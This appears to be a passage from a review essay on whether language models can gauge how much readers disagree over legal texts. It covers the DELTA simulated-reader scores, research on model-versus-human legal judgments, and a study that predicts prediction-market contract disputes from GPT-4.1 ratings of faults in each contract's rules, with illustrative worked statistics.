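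An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which looks much better than the 0.48 for DELTA, but the two figures measure different things. Purushothama and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which way people lean, while Dong and colleagues tested whether simulated readers could predict how divided people are. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other, as in these invented figures:

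| Claim | People who say "covered" | Model's probability of "covered" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% |

The model gives the majority answer every time, with an R² of 0.42, but its confidence is highest on claims 2 and 3, which divide people most. Using its uncertainty to find the two most contested claims would therefore select the wrong ones.

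The study tested GPT-4 and openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters, all of which are now old. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but that its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Stable answers are easier for researchers to work with, but they may hide disagreement among real readers.

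### Simulated readers with too little variety

*Generative Gap Filling* presents an optimistic view of using models in legal interpretation and cites several studies in which they accurately simulated people's answers to legal tasks. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) supports a more limited version of this claim. In studies of negligence, consent and contracts, models reproduced the direction of the effects found in people but often exaggerated or understated their size. For instance, social norms influenced models' judgments of negligence more than they influenced people's.

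*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers often fell within the range of human answers, but the models' answers varied less than people's. Model and human answers also differed systematically on 19 of the questions. On one question about immigrant detention, a randomly chosen model gave a higher answer than a randomly chosen person about 94 per cent of the time.

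A lack of variety among simulated readers could greatly reduce a DELTA score. If 30 per cent of people would dissent from the majority but only 10 per cent of simulated readers do, the score falls from 0.84 to 0.36. If the simulation lowered every policy's score this way without changing their order, the rank correlation with people could still be perfect. The rank correlation of 0.48 from the campus test therefore shows roughly how well the simulation ordered the policies, but not whether it produced the right amount of disagreement.

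Letting simulated readers talk to each other may add to the problem. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of models with the human groups whose discussions they replayed, and found that the models agreed too much. DELTA avoids this particular risk because its readers answer separately.

Waldon and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that readers of a contract tend to overestimate how many others share their interpretation. This complicates the proposal to ask panel members what percentage of readers would choose each reading.

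Suppose 60 per cent of people choose one reading and 40 per cent the other, and everyone thinks 70 per cent of people agree with them. Each person overestimates agreement with their own reading, but the average estimate for the majority reading is only 54 per cent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). Averaging the estimates therefore makes the split look more even than it is. If people's motives are not a concern, counting their own readings directly would be more accurate.

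### Predicting disputes over prediction-market contracts

Prediction markets provide many written rules and a record of later disputes. Traders buy contracts on whether an event will happen, and each contract's rules state how the platform will decide the outcome. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders staked about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform", according to *It's Not on the House* by the law firm Steptoe. She appeared briefly in the background of another singer's show, without a microphone.

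Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) gives the example of a contract on whether a football announcer would say "turf". After a tackle, he said that one player "turfs" another.

Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal used such contracts in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), an article in Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and governance. They collected the rules of 10,000 contracts from the platforms Polymarket and Kalshi, and focused on disputes at Polymarket because its records were clearer. GPT-4.1 graded each rule from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten possible faults. Hall and Paschal then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from these grades.

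Its AUC was about 0.75 on contracts not used in training. AUC, called AUROC in the studies of clarification, is here the chance that a random disputed contract has a higher predicted risk than a random undisputed one.

When disputes are rare, most contracts with high risk scores can end without one, even if the AUC is 0.75. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 contracts are disputed and that the risk scores of the disputed and undisputed contracts follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that flags a fifth of the undisputed contracts would also flag about 55 of the disputed ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of the roughly 2,035 flagged contracts would end in dispute. The scores could help a platform decide which rules to review first, but they would be a weak reason to reject a particular contract.

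The most informative faults were a vague central question, an unclear description of the person or thing that counts, and no named source for the outcome. Hall and Paschal point out that the wording may not cause the disputes, since an event that is hard to judge is also hard to write a contract about. They also worry that GPT-4.1 may have learned about famous disputes during training, and plan a test on contracts that have not yet resolved.

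Financial interests can also affect disputes. Holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA settle Polymarket's disputes, and the investment firm a16z crypto warns in *When prediction markets fail* that large holders may vote on contracts they have bet on. Their votes could affect the outcome even when the contract's text is clear. Traders who expect to win the vote also have more reason to start a dispute.

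Differences in method could explain why GPT-4.1 did well here without simulated readers while direct ratings did poorly in the DELTA study. GPT-4.1 checked one kind of document for ten specific faults, and the statistical model learned from real disputes how much weight to give each fault, advantages that a single rating from 1 to 7 lacks. The main objection that Dong and colleagues raise is that someone has to develop a new list of faults for each kind of text.

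### Spread itself remains untested

Hall and Paschal scored texts against a list of faults and did not measure how much readers' interpretations differed. Their success shows that a model can find signs of future disputes in a text, but not that disagreement among readers is one of those signs. No published study appears to have tested this directly, and Dong and colleagues leave it for future work. Martínez's 180 court cases come close to such a test, but all of them involve texts that had already led to litigation, so there are no undisputed texts for comparison.

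The prediction-market records would make such a test possible. A researcher could take contracts that have not yet resolved, write several possible events for each, and ask people whether each event should count as a yes. The researcher would later compare the spread of their answers with the record of disputes, among contracts with similar topics and amounts of money at stake. Running the ten-fault list on the same contracts would show whether the spread adds information beyond the list.

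The researcher should write the events in advance. If they waited and tested one contract with Cardi B's silent appearance but another with an ordinary result, the spread would reflect how strange the event was as much as how clear the rule was.

People would probably agree about most of the events a drafter would imagine in advance, such as Cardi B singing two songs or staying at home. If one of ten imagined events had her standing in the background without a microphone, and readers divided evenly on it, the contract would still score only 0.10. If nobody thought of that event, the score would be zero.
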